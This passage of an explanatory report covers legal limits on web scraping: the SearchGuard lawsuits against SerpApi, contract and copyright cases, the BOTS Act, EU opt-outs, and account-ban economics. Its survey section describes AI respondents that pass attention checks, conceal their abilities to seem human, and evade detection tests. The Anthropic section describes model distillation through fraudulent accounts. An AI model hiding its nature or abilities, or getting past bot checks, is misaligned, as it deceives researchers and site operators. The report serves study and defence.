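Google alleges that SearchGuard blocked SerpApi at first, but that SerpApi soon found ways to make its queries look human. Google also accuses SerpApi of sharing the result of one solved challenge with browsers that never solved any. *Proof-of-Agentness* described this pattern, in which passing one demanding challenge allows many requests that take little effort.

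### Google v. SerpApi

Google sued SerpApi on 19 December 2025, accusing it of getting past SearchGuard and of providing a service that does so. On 20 July 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed both claims. PPC Land reports that she did so on two separate grounds.

One was that many search results contain nothing copyrighted. Google had described its results as public information arranged by relevance, "often" with a Knowledge Panel, an information box that may include licensed images. If a page has no copyrighted content, SearchGuard cannot control access to a copyrighted work. The judge permanently dismissed that part of the case.

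Her other ground covered pages that do show a licensed image. Google had licences to display such images, but it did not allege any licence terms showing that the owners had authorised SearchGuard. She allowed Google to try again on this part of the claim.

Google filed an amended complaint on 10 August that named four sources of permission. PPC Land's *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open* describes the main licence, which covers millions of works. In a motion two weeks later, SerpApi (2026) disputed all four:

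| Source of permission | Google's account | SerpApi's reply |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed licensing partner | Google must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised access | This could mean ordinary protection of Google's internal servers |
| An unnamed content provider | Google must ensure that third parties cannot download the content | A ban on downloads is not a ban on access |
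| Reddit | Reddit can authorise barriers around posts that its users license to it | Google quoted Reddit's description of their agreement, not the agreement |
| Google's Privacy Policy | The policy authorises barriers around licensed content | The policy only tells users what Google does with their data |

SerpApi added that the only images identified in the complaint were old photographs of the baseball players Babe Ruth and Willie Mays. It said the Ruth photograph dates from 1921 and is in the public domain.

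On 9 November, the judge rejected all four sources. She called the allegations about the licensing partner "bare and conclusory", according to Novaknown. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google had until 30 November to amend again, or the case would end for good. It is unclear from news coverage up to early December whether Google refiled.

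### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

Reddit licenses its users' discussions to Google and OpenAI. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) alleges that Perplexity obtained these discussions without a licence by using SerpApi to extract Reddit snippets from Google's results, and that Perplexity's citations to Reddit increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop.

On 31 July 2026, eleven days after Google's first defeat, Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York let Reddit's main Section 1201 claims proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* gives his reasoning:

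1. At least some Reddit snippets are plausibly creative enough for copyright. The rule that short phrases get no protection covers names and slogans, not excerpts of several sentences.
2. SearchGuard can control access even though people get through it. Engelmayer compared it to a door with facial recognition that opens for a home's residents but not for other visitors.
3. Reddit plausibly authorised Google to use SearchGuard. An owner need only have authorised access barriers in general, not this particular one.
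4. SerpApi plausibly circumvented the barrier by disguising automated queries.
5. Perplexity plausibly circumvented it too, because it allegedly set the parameters and ran the queries itself.

Engelmayer also distinguished using a tool from supplying one. Perplexity faces a claim for using a tool, while SerpApi faces claims for both. He dismissed another claim, that SerpApi supplied a tool for defeating a copy control, because SearchGuard does not restrict what visitors do with the results once they have them.

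The comparison with a house is imperfect, because a homeowner chooses the residents, whereas SearchGuard is meant to admit anyone who searches by hand. But the law's definition gives the ruling a firmer basis. When a person's browser has to answer the JavaScript challenge before the results appear, it is going through a process. The Lexmark principle gives SerpApi little help in that situation, because people face the same barrier without noticing it.

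### Where the two rulings conflict

SerpApi mostly won one of the two cases over the same barrier and mostly lost the other, but the judges agreed on more than the outcomes suggest.

| Question | Google's case | Reddit's case |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company sue over works it does not own? | Yes | Yes |
| Can disguising automated queries be circumvention? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the plaintiff show that owners authorised SearchGuard? | No | Yes, for now |
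| Does the law cover results with no copyrighted content? | No | The claim concerned Reddit snippets, some plausibly copyrighted |
| Can a barrier control access if people pass it? | Neither ground for dismissal depended on this | Yes |

The rulings conflict most sharply over authority. Both plaintiffs relied on the agreement between Google and Reddit, but Engelmayer accepted Reddit's account of it and Gonzalez Rogers found Google's insufficient. This is partly because Reddit could describe its own restrictions and the rights its users grant it, while Google, by SerpApi's account, had quoted Reddit's lawsuit. Engelmayer distinguished Google's July defeat on the ground that Google had alleged little more than that licences existed.

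The judges may also disagree about the law. Engelmayer required only broad permission to control access. Gonzalez Rogers accepted that permission need not be a written contract, but she wanted facts connecting the permission to SearchGuard. A licence that requires Google to protect content "reasonably" might satisfy Engelmayer but not Gonzalez Rogers.

Neither judge has decided what happened. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they make a plausible claim, which is a lower standard than probable. Reddit still has to prove that SearchGuard works as it described, that owners authorised it and that the defendants got around it. Schwartz points out that Google's November defeat does not mean that scraping search results is lawful. The rulings come from district courts in different circuits, so neither judge has to follow the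 other.

### When an AI agent solves the CAPTCHA

None of these cases involves a user-directed agent reading a page for one person. The nearest precedent on CAPTCHAs is *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which the court treated a CAPTCHA as an access control because it required visitors to supply information in a way that kept automated programs out. Chambers raises the question of whether courts will still consider CAPTCHAs "effective" as AI agents become able to solve them.

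CAPTCHAs can probably still count as effective access controls once AI agents can solve them, at least for a while. The law defines an effective measure by what it requires in ordinary operation, and courts continued to treat disc encryption as an access control after software could break it. This becomes harder to argue if agents pass CAPTCHAs as routinely as people do, since CAPTCHAs would then no longer keep automation out.

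Solving a CAPTCHA is less clearly circumvention. An agent that picks out the traffic lights has given the correct answer, much as the company in the password case supplied a valid password. The counterargument is that the barrier requires an answer from a human, so a correct answer from software does not satisfy it. Novaknown lists CAPTCHA-solving among the methods that Gonzalez Rogers accepted as circumvention, alongside spoofed browsers and rotating addresses. SerpApi's alleged sharing of passes is an easier case for Google, because the browsers that received them never went through the challenge.

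Who circumvented the barrier may matter too. Perplexity allegedly ran its own queries for Reddit snippets. If an agent instead solves a CAPTCHA in a customer's browser, its maker could argue that the customer got past the barrier, as Perplexity successfully argued about access to Amazon. The maker might then face a claim for supplying a circumvention tool, but the law targets tools primarily designed for circumvention. A dedicated CAPTCHA solver fits that description better than a general shopping assistant.

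Section 1201 may also give little protection to the checks on sign-up forms. A form for opening an email account, for example, usually controls access to a service that holds little copyrighted work. Under Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning, using a bot to get past such a check and create fake accounts may not violate Section 1201, though it may violate other laws.

### Public facts and paid licences

Critics fear that Section 1201 will give websites a private right to control public information. McCarthy (2026) makes this argument about *Cordova* in *This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law”*, noting that sites deliver nearly everything through some mix of encryption, temporary tokens, rate limits and bot checks. If each of these is an access control, ordinary data collection could count as circumvention, and sites could use federal law to enforce their preferences about how people view their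 pages.

Gonzalez Rogers's first ruling answers part of this objection, since a site cannot use Section 1201 to guard pages that contain only facts and links. But the ruling protects scrapers less in practice, because they cannot tell before getting past SearchGuard whether a results page will include a licensed photograph. If Google eventually proves that copyright owners authorised the barrier, one such photograph could make it risky to collect the uncopyrighted facts on the same page. Search Engine Journal warns that Google's theory would let any platform displaying licensed content block automated access to public pages.

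McCarthy wants courts to require some connection between circumvention and copyright infringement. Appeals courts are split on whether to require one. The requirement would leave more room for fair use, such as research that copies text only to analyse it. Engelmayer did not choose between the two approaches because he found that Reddit had alleged a sufficient connection anyway. The choice could decide many scraping cases, especially if a scraper keeps only facts.

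The opposing argument is that companies won't pay for a data licence if they can get the data without one. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its licence, while SerpApi charges roughly $9 to $25 per thousand searches. Engelmayer found it plausible that SerpApi's service had cost Reddit money by removing Perplexity's reason to buy a licence. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* predicts that the ruling will favour companies whose contracts include usage limits and the right to deploy barriers.

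Reddit also has a non-financial interest in its users' privacy. People post there about addiction, trauma and mental health, and copies collected through search results may survive after they delete their posts. Engelmayer accepted this as a plausible injury to Reddit's reputation. But copyright is an awkward way to protect privacy, because it protects the expression in a post and not the facts the post reveals.

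The licensing argument is stronger for Reddit than for Google. Reddit sells access to the material it wants to protect, so a company that respects the barrier can pay for lawful access. Google offers much less access to its search results. Novaknown reports that Google's Custom Search service allows at most 10,000 queries a day, is closed to new customers and will shut on 1 January 2027, while Google's full-web service is available only to selected partners. SerpApi's customers include companies that measure how websites rank on Google, and an enforceable barrier would leave many of them with nothing comparable to buy.

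Google presents its lawsuit as a defence of other people's rights. In *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), writes that SerpApi overrides the choices of websites and copyright owners about access to their content. That makes it reasonable to require evidence that the owners chose SearchGuard. The argument is also awkward for Google, which must emphasise how much of other people's copyrighted work its results contain in order to win. Meredith Rose of the advocacy group Public Knowledge observed that the company had talked itself "into a little bit of a corner".

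Requiring the copyright owners' permission may not restrain platforms for long. Google and its partners could name bot detection in their next licences, which would remove most of SerpApi's objections to the current ones. Platforms' claims would then depend mainly on whether the barrier protects copyrighted work and whether courts require a connection to infringement. For facts on public pages, those questions matter more than the wording of a private licence.

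## Other legal limits on scraping: site terms, ticket-bot law and European opt-outs

A website's terms of service can forbid scraping facts as well as copyrighted work, and they can ban AI agents outright. Amazon's amended complaint against Perplexity relies mostly on contract law for this reason. But terms bind only visitors who have agreed to them, and judges disagree about how far copyright law overrides them.

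### When terms bind a visitor

US lawyers distinguish two kinds of online terms. A visitor accepts "click-wrap" terms by pressing a button or ticking a box, usually when opening an account. "Browse-wrap" terms are posted on the site, often behind a link at the foot of the page, and the site's owner claims that anyone who keeps browsing accepts them.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), Judge William Alsup of the federal district court in San Francisco applied the Ninth Circuit's test for posted terms. They bind a visitor in either of two situations:

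- The visitor actually knows about the terms and carries on.
- The site gives reasonably conspicuous notice, and the visitor does something, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously shows agreement.

Someone who reads an article and never scrolls to the footer has therefore probably not agreed to the site's terms. A scraping company is easier to bind because the site can send it the terms in a letter. McCarthy (2024) writes in *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta* that courts had traditionally held scrapers liable if they knew a site's terms banned scraping and continued anyway, whether or not they had logged in.

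### Meta's terms and logged-out scraping

Bright Data, an Israeli company, sells scraped data and scraping tools. Its products included a set of 615 million Instagram records priced at $860,000. The company also advertised through its own Facebook and Instagram accounts. When Meta told it in late 2022 to stop scraping, Bright Data closed the accounts and kept collecting public pages. Meta sued for breach of contract.

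In January 2024, Judge Edward Chen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Bright Data without a trial. He found no evidence that the company had scraped while logged in, so the case depended on whether Meta's terms covered logged-out visitors. The terms governed "your use" of Facebook and Instagram, and Chen read "use" as what account holders do while logged in. People without accounts did not see the terms until they began to sign up. Facebook's 2009 terms had expressly covered visitors who were not members, but Meta later removed that clause.

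Meta also argued that its scraping ban still applied after Bright Data closed its accounts, but Chen refused to read the contract as binding Bright Data for life.

Meta cited Bright Data's bypassing of its CAPTCHAs as evidence that the company had reached private data. Chen replied that bypassing a CAPTCHA "is different from accessing a password-protected site", repeating his words from an early ruling in *hiQ*. In that ruling he had adopted Orin Kerr's argument that a CAPTCHA only slows visitors down.

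The ruling does not make all logged-out scraping lawful, because a site can write broader terms. McCarthy asked whether Meta could amend its terms and send another letter. Meta instead dropped its remaining claim in February 2024 and waived its right to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd*.

### X's terms and copyright law

The terms of X, formerly Twitter, covered anyone who registered or merely viewed the site, the kind of clause that Meta had removed. When X sued Bright Data, Judge Alsup agreed that the terms bound the company because it knew about them and kept scraping. X still lost the first round in May 2024, on one ground concerning copying and another concerning access to its servers.

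The copying claims failed because Alsup found that they conflicted with federal copyright law. X's users own their posts and give X a non-exclusive licence, which lets X display the posts but gives it no right to stop others from copying them. X was trying to gain that right through its terms. Alsup identified three conflicts:

1. Copyright owners may decide who copies their work, but X's terms would let X decide for them.
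2. Anyone may make fair use of a copyrighted work without permission, but X would require permission and payment.
3. Congress left facts and other unoriginal material free to copy, but X would control user names, likes and short comments too.

He also explained why X didn't take ownership of the posts. If it did, it could lose the legal protections that platforms have when they carry other people's content.

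The access claims failed at first because X had not described any real damage. One was trespass to chattels, a claim for interfering with someone's movable property, which in California requires harm to the property. A claim for breach of contract also requires damage, and Alsup would not assume that a scraper burdens a server more than a person with a browser does.

X then alleged that scrapers made up only 3–5% of its total traffic, but 10–20% at some moments and 99% of requests to some parts of the site. It said it had to buy 10–20% more server capacity as a result, at a cost of over $100 million a year. In his second *X Corp. v. Bright Data* order, in November 2024, Alsup let the access claims proceed, including breach of contract, but again rejected the copying claims. The figures were allegations about scrapers in general, and X had not shown how much of the cost Bright Data caused.

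On this view, a site can use its terms to protect its servers from overload, but not to control facts and other people's posts. That would help a site against a scraper that takes ten million pages, but the site would probably struggle to prove damage from one customer whose agent opens ten pages a day.

Other courts may not follow Alsup. Skadden (2024) said his reading may depart from many years of case law, in which courts mostly asked whether a contract claim contained an "extra element" beyond copying. X and Bright Data reached a settlement in principle in June 2025 (Eslinger, 2025, *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper*). Neither Bright Data case has produced an appeals ruling on these questions.

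### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic tests the same conflict between contract and copyright. In June 2025, Reddit sued in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic had scraped Reddit users' posts to train Claude. It brought state-law claims for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with contract and unfair competition, but did not claim copyright infringement.

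Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, the intellectual property lawyer Vivek Jayaram suggests that Reddit wanted to avoid this because pure copyright claims are harder to prove. Fair use, which has helped AI companies in copyright cases, is also no defence to breach of contract.

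Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to the state court in March 2026. She applied the extra-element test, under which copyright law displaces a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the claim protects a right equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights. Reddit's posts met the first condition, but she held that none of the five claims met the second, because they concerned how Anthropic gained access, strain on Reddit's servers, users' privacy and false statements by Anthropic.

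Rijo's *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (2026) stresses that the order decides where the case will be heard, not who wins. Thompson wrote that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but she relied on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer. She also had to resolve any doubt in favour of the state court. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer accepted that the user agreement lets bots onto the site but forbids scraping, while calling the supposed contract "an allegation of a bargain".

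A New York ruling shows how uncertain the extra-element test is. The judge dismissed Reddit's unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims against SerpApi and Perplexity because copyright law displaced them, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2026). Thompson had let Reddit keep claims with the same names against Anthropic.

In June, Anthropic raised the copyright argument again in the state court when it asked for the case to be dismissed. It argued that Reddit was enforcing rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those in copyright law, according to MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026). The "in conflict with" part resembles Alsup's reasoning, under which Reddit's claims could fail even if they pass the extra-element test. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August, according to Daily Journal's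 *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (2026) reported that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about privacy but did not indicate how he would rule.

Privacy is probably Reddit's best answer to Alsup's reasoning. He wrote that copyright law should not displace a platform's claims to protect its users' privacy, but that X was "happy to allow the extraction and copying" if it got paid. Reddit also sells access to its users' posts, so Anthropic can make the same objection. Reddit's position will be stronger if it can show that paying customers must respect users' choices, such as deleting a post, and that Anthropic did not respect them.

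### When an agent clicks "agree"

An AI agent that opens an account may accept the terms without its user ever seeing them. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even if an "electronic agent" formed it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Nearly every US state has a similar law, under which a program can form a contract without anyone reviewing what it did.

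If a user tells an agent to open an account at a shop and the agent ticks the box accepting the terms, the user has probably accepted them. The Ninth Circuit's view of Perplexity's Assistant as a tool supports this, because a person who uses a tool to sign a contract has still signed it. This is less clear if the user only asked the agent to buy batteries and it opened an account because the shop required one. A court would then have to decide whether the request included permission to accept a contract.

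If an agent reads a site's posted terms but its user does not, it is unclear whether the user has "actual knowledge" of them. A human assistant's knowledge often counts as the employer's. But if an AI agent is only a tool, it has no knowledge that could count as the user's, and the site would have to show that its notice reached the user.

A user bound by the terms is probably in breach if the agent ignores them, even if the user doesn't know, because liability for breach does not usually depend on fault. The shop would struggle to prove that it lost money when one customer's agent bought batteries, so its practical remedy is to close the account. Sheridan and colleagues advise retailers to ban automated agents explicitly in their terms and to obtain conspicuous consent.

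The agent's developer may never have accepted the shop's terms, but the shop could accuse it of inducing customers who did accept them to break them. In California, the shop would have to prove that it had a valid contract with the customer, that the developer knew about the contract and intentionally acted in ways designed to cause a breach, and that a breach occurred and caused damage. Alsup let X bring such a claim against Bright Data for selling scraping tools to customers who had accepted X's terms. Sending the developer a cease-and-desist letter would help the shop prove that the developer knew about the contract, but the shop would still have to prove damage and that the developer's acts were designed to cause a breach.

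### The BOTS Act

For event tickets, US law protects a purchase limit directly. Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act in 2016 after brokers used software to buy large numbers of tickets for resale. The Act makes two things illegal:

- getting around a security measure or other technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or the rules on the order in which people buy
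- selling a ticket that someone obtained this way, if the seller took part in the violation, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it

The Act covers public events such as concerts, plays and sports at venues that hold more than 200 people. It exempts security research and investigations of violations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce it, and the FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Ticket sellers and fans cannot sue under it.

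Despite its name, the Act does not ban bots as such. An agent that keeps to a four-ticket limit when buying for its user could still violate the Act by getting around a control that protects the queue. Someone who buys a hundred tickets by hand through false accounts may violate it without using a bot.

The FTC brought its first cases in January 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. The settlements imposed $31 million in penalties, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. In August 2025, the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that the company and its affiliates had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts, many of them fake or bought, to obtain at least 379,776 tickets in about a year. They allegedly paid nearly $57 million for the tickets and resold some of them for about $64 million.

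For example, the FTC alleged in that complaint that the broker used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to a Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six per person. That averages between five and six tickets per account, so a system that counted only by account could have missed the violation. This makes it a Sybil attack of the kind that personhood credentials are meant to prevent.

In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, alleging that the companies knowingly let brokers exceed ticket limits and profited from the resales. According to the complaint, an internal review had found that five brokers controlled 6,345 Ticketmaster accounts and held 246,407 tickets. A company that earns fees from resales may not want its own checks to work well, and a law against bypassing those checks only partly solves that problem.

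No general federal law protects purchase limits on goods other than tickets. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed one, the Stopping Grinch Bots Act, for popular toys, shoes and electronics. Tickets are easier to legislate for because the limit is explicit, the supply is fixed and the harm to other buyers is easy to see. Most websites post no such limit, and many want some automated visitors. A general ban on getting past bot checks could also cover price comparison, research and tools for disabled people.

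### Article 4 and the European opt-out

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone, including a company, to copy works for text and data mining (using software to analyse text or data for patterns). The person must have lawful access to the work, and the copyright holder must not have expressly reserved the right to mine it. For works online, the holder should make this reservation, or opt-out, in an "appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". Article 3 gives universities and other research organisations a separate exception, which does not allow opt-outs.

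This gives robots.txt a legal effect that it lacks under Section 1201. In Europe, a crawler that ignores a valid opt-out loses the protection of Article 4, so its copies may infringe copyright.

robots.txt is still an awkward way to express a choice about copyright. It names crawlers and paths, not purposes, so a publisher that wants to appear in search results but stay out of AI training depends on companies using a different crawler name for each. In 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled against news publishers that had blocked only certain AI crawlers by name, because this did not reserve their rights against a different company. The site also controls the file, while the copyright may belong to a photographer whose pictures appear there.

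Courts in Hamburg have considered whether ordinary sentences can serve as an opt-out. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock photo site in 2021 while building a dataset for AI training. The site's terms banned automated programs. In September 2024, the regional court ruled for LAION under the research exception but suggested that plain language might count as machine-readable, since AI can understand it. The higher regional court also ruled for LAION in December 2025, but found the site's wording had not been machine-readable by the technical standards of 2021.

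The date of the copying matters because a language model can now read a site's terms and recognise a ban on mining. If courts judge each opt-out by the technology available at the time of copying, a ban written in plain sentences may be enough for more recent scraping. But checking one small file takes far less computing than having a model interpret the terms of millions of sites, so AI companies could reasonably ask for a standard signal. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice in 2025 whether Article 4 covers the training of a chatbot, but did not ask what form an opt-out must take.

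Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs with state-of-the-art technology. According to the Act's preamble, this requirement applies wherever the training took place. A voluntary code of practice commits its signatories to follow robots.txt. Because the requirement applies to model providers, it does not directly cover a scraping company that only sells data.

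European law also gives contracts more scope to restrict scraping than Alsup's approach does. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that a site's terms could restrict scraping of a database that neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protected. National contract law still determines whether the visitor accepted the terms.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits scraping, because it covers personal data even when people have made it public. A scraper needs a legal basis. It can rarely ask everyone for consent, so it usually has to show that its legitimate interests outweigh the interests of the people concerned. It must also respect their rights, such as the right to object. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI €30.5 million over a database of scraped photographs, and its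 French counterpart fined KASPR €240,000 for collecting LinkedIn users' contact details, including some that they had chosen to hide. In guidance from 2025, the French authority tells AI developers to exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA.

### Which law may apply

The table assumes that no special permission or exception applies. Data protection law may apply in the EU whenever the pages contain personal data.

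| Act | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public pages with software | The CFAA probably does not apply; contract law may if the visitor knows the terms | Article 4 allows copying for data mining unless the owner has opted out; database rights may limit bulk copying |
| Ignoring robots.txt | Not circumvention under Section 1201, according to one district court; may support other claims | Copyright infringement, if the file contains a valid opt-out |
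| Scraping behind a login | The CFAA, especially after the site has revoked access; contract law | National laws against illegal access, if the scraper breaks a security measure; contract law |
| Passing a CAPTCHA with software | Section 1201, if the CAPTCHA controls access to copyrighted work; contract law | National laws on technical protection of copyrighted work, if the CAPTCHA qualifies |
| Buying past a limit | The BOTS Act for event tickets; contract law for other goods | A ban on traders reselling event tickets to consumers after using software to evade limits; contract law for other goods |

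## Misuse by people: fake accounts, survey fraud and the copying of AI models

A lawsuit takes months, and the website must be able to name the defendant. When a spammer or fraudster uses a false name, the practical remedy is to close the account. AI companies also rely on closing accounts, because people who use a model to run scams or write malware usually do so through an account. A ban stops them only if getting another account costs more than they earn from the misuse.

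### When a ban holds

Suppose misuse earns v a day, an account lasts d days before the platform closes it, and a new account costs P. Coming back pays if:

vd > P

If an account earns $2 a day (v) and costs $5 (P), the buyer loses $1 if it lasts two days and makes $1 if it lasts three. Five dollars is roughly the price of a phone-verified account in Japan. At the US average price of 26 cents, the account would pay for itself in about three hours.

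Someone also has to operate the account. If that costs c a day, coming back pays if:

(v − c)d > P

A hired worker who costs $1.80 a day leaves a daily profit of 20 cents, so a $5 account has to last more than 25 days to make money. An AI agent that does the same work for 10 cents a day leaves $1.90, so the account has to last only three days. A platform that closed abusive accounts after a week would make the worker unprofitable but not the agent. Closing them after two days would make both unprofitable.

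Cheaper labour matters most when labour takes up most of the earnings, and much less when the work was already automated or accounts are the main expense. The model also treats each account separately, although a platform that finds a hundred accounts sharing one bank card can close them all at once.

### An AI respondent for online surveys

Paid surveys suit this model because both the pay and the cost of answering are known. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent to see whether it could pass as a person.

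The program has two layers. One reads the survey page and enters the answers, with simulated reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The other uses a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests, to choose the answers. Each run starts with an invented person's age, sex, race, education, income, state and party, and the program keeps track of its earlier answers. An 88-year-old persona, for example, reported having children but spending no time at their sports events. The prompt is about 500 words long and contains no guidance on particular questions.

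Westwood gave each of 300 personas 20 attention checks, which test whether a respondent is reading carefully. The program made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also hid its abilities by declining 97.7% of requests to do things that are easy for an AI model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution.

To save time, Westwood generated the answers for these experiments without the simulated typing and mouse movements. The 99.8% figure therefore shows that the answers were convincing, but not that the program would have escaped a detector that tracks behaviour.

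A typical survey cost about $0.05 to complete and might pay $1.50. At that profit, a $5 account pays for itself after four surveys.

Westwood also calculated how many fake answers would have changed the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 would have reversed which candidate was ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. Few were needed because the race was close. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents, so a one-point lead was about 16 people.

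At five cents each, 52 answers cost $2.60, but the attacker also needs the pollster to invite 52 of their accounts. If a survey company invited 1,600 of its 100,000 members at random, an attacker would need about 3,250 fake accounts among them to expect 52 invitations. At $5 each, those accounts would cost $16,250. Westwood acknowledges this obstacle and thinks polls that recruit people by postal address or random phone calls are probably immune.

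### How many agents are taking surveys

Survey companies replied that passing one survey is much easier than staying on a panel, the pool of members a company recruits from. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent would have to build a credible account history and get past checks that compare behaviour across many surveys. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's study, rejected their reply. One of the five authors works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it.

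Andrew Gordon, who works at Prolific, makes the economic case for safeguards in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*. Well-run platforms allow one account per person and limit how many surveys each member receives. Members caught cheating lose their earnings and are permanently banned. In terms of the model, these rules lower v, shorten d and raise P. Gordon also objects that Westwood never compared the AI respondent with real people, a limitation Westwood's paper acknowledges.

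In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) compared people with AI agents in October, giving 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several kinds of agent. They kept the five tests that caught agents without flagging many people, then ran the survey on seven platforms.

| Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
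|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 37.0% | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of the people tested in person. The rates for the other platforms are not direct counts of AI agents, because a person who looks up an answer or pastes text can also fail. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question.

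A study funded by Prolific found fewer agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Gordon, the lead author, suspects that older scripted bots wrote the flagged responses, because those responses were poor and the chatbots tested in the study did better than people on nearly every measure. Westwood declined to collaborate on the study. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said that outsiders cannot check the detector.

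The two studies report different levels of contamination, but Mechanical Turk was by far the worst in both. The platform stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build agents that could evade detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. A seventh designer, who knew every test and could practise on them, built an agent that evaded all four tests it targeted, which did not include reCAPTCHA. But the agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1.

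*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), a commentary on the study, argues that "simple economics" currently protects surveys from such an agent, but that the cost of running agents has been falling fast. If the cost halved three times, the agent would spend 78 cents to earn $1. It would then have to complete 23 surveys, at a profit of 22 cents each, to recover the price of a $5 account, so a panel that caught it sooner would make the fraud unprofitable. Keeping the tests secret also helps, but researchers normally publish their methods.

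Passing only the attention checks in a survey costs almost nothing. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), Panda, Chona and colleagues ran three small, freely available models on a single computer. All three passed every attention check on the question pages of a test survey, and 600 runs took about three hours. The page's code made this easier because the agent could read from it what kind of answer to enter in each field.

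A survey that doesn't require accounts has much less protection. In September 2025, podiatry researchers posted an online questionnaire and expected about 60 responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* reports that they received 32 in the first three weeks and that the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. They suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. A simple script might have produced as many, but they would probably have been easier to discard.

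### Copying AI models through fraudulent accounts

AI companies have the same problem with their own accounts. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a company's model if it can ask the model enough questions.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using distillation to copy abilities of its model Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through commercial resellers.

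Individual requests often looked harmless. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Some accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Anthropic used network addresses and other data attached to the requests to identify who was behind them. In Moonshot's case, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff.

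Bans did little to stop the resellers, who replaced each closed account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic responded with new detectors and shared its evidence with other AI companies. It also tightened the checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types fraudsters had exploited most.

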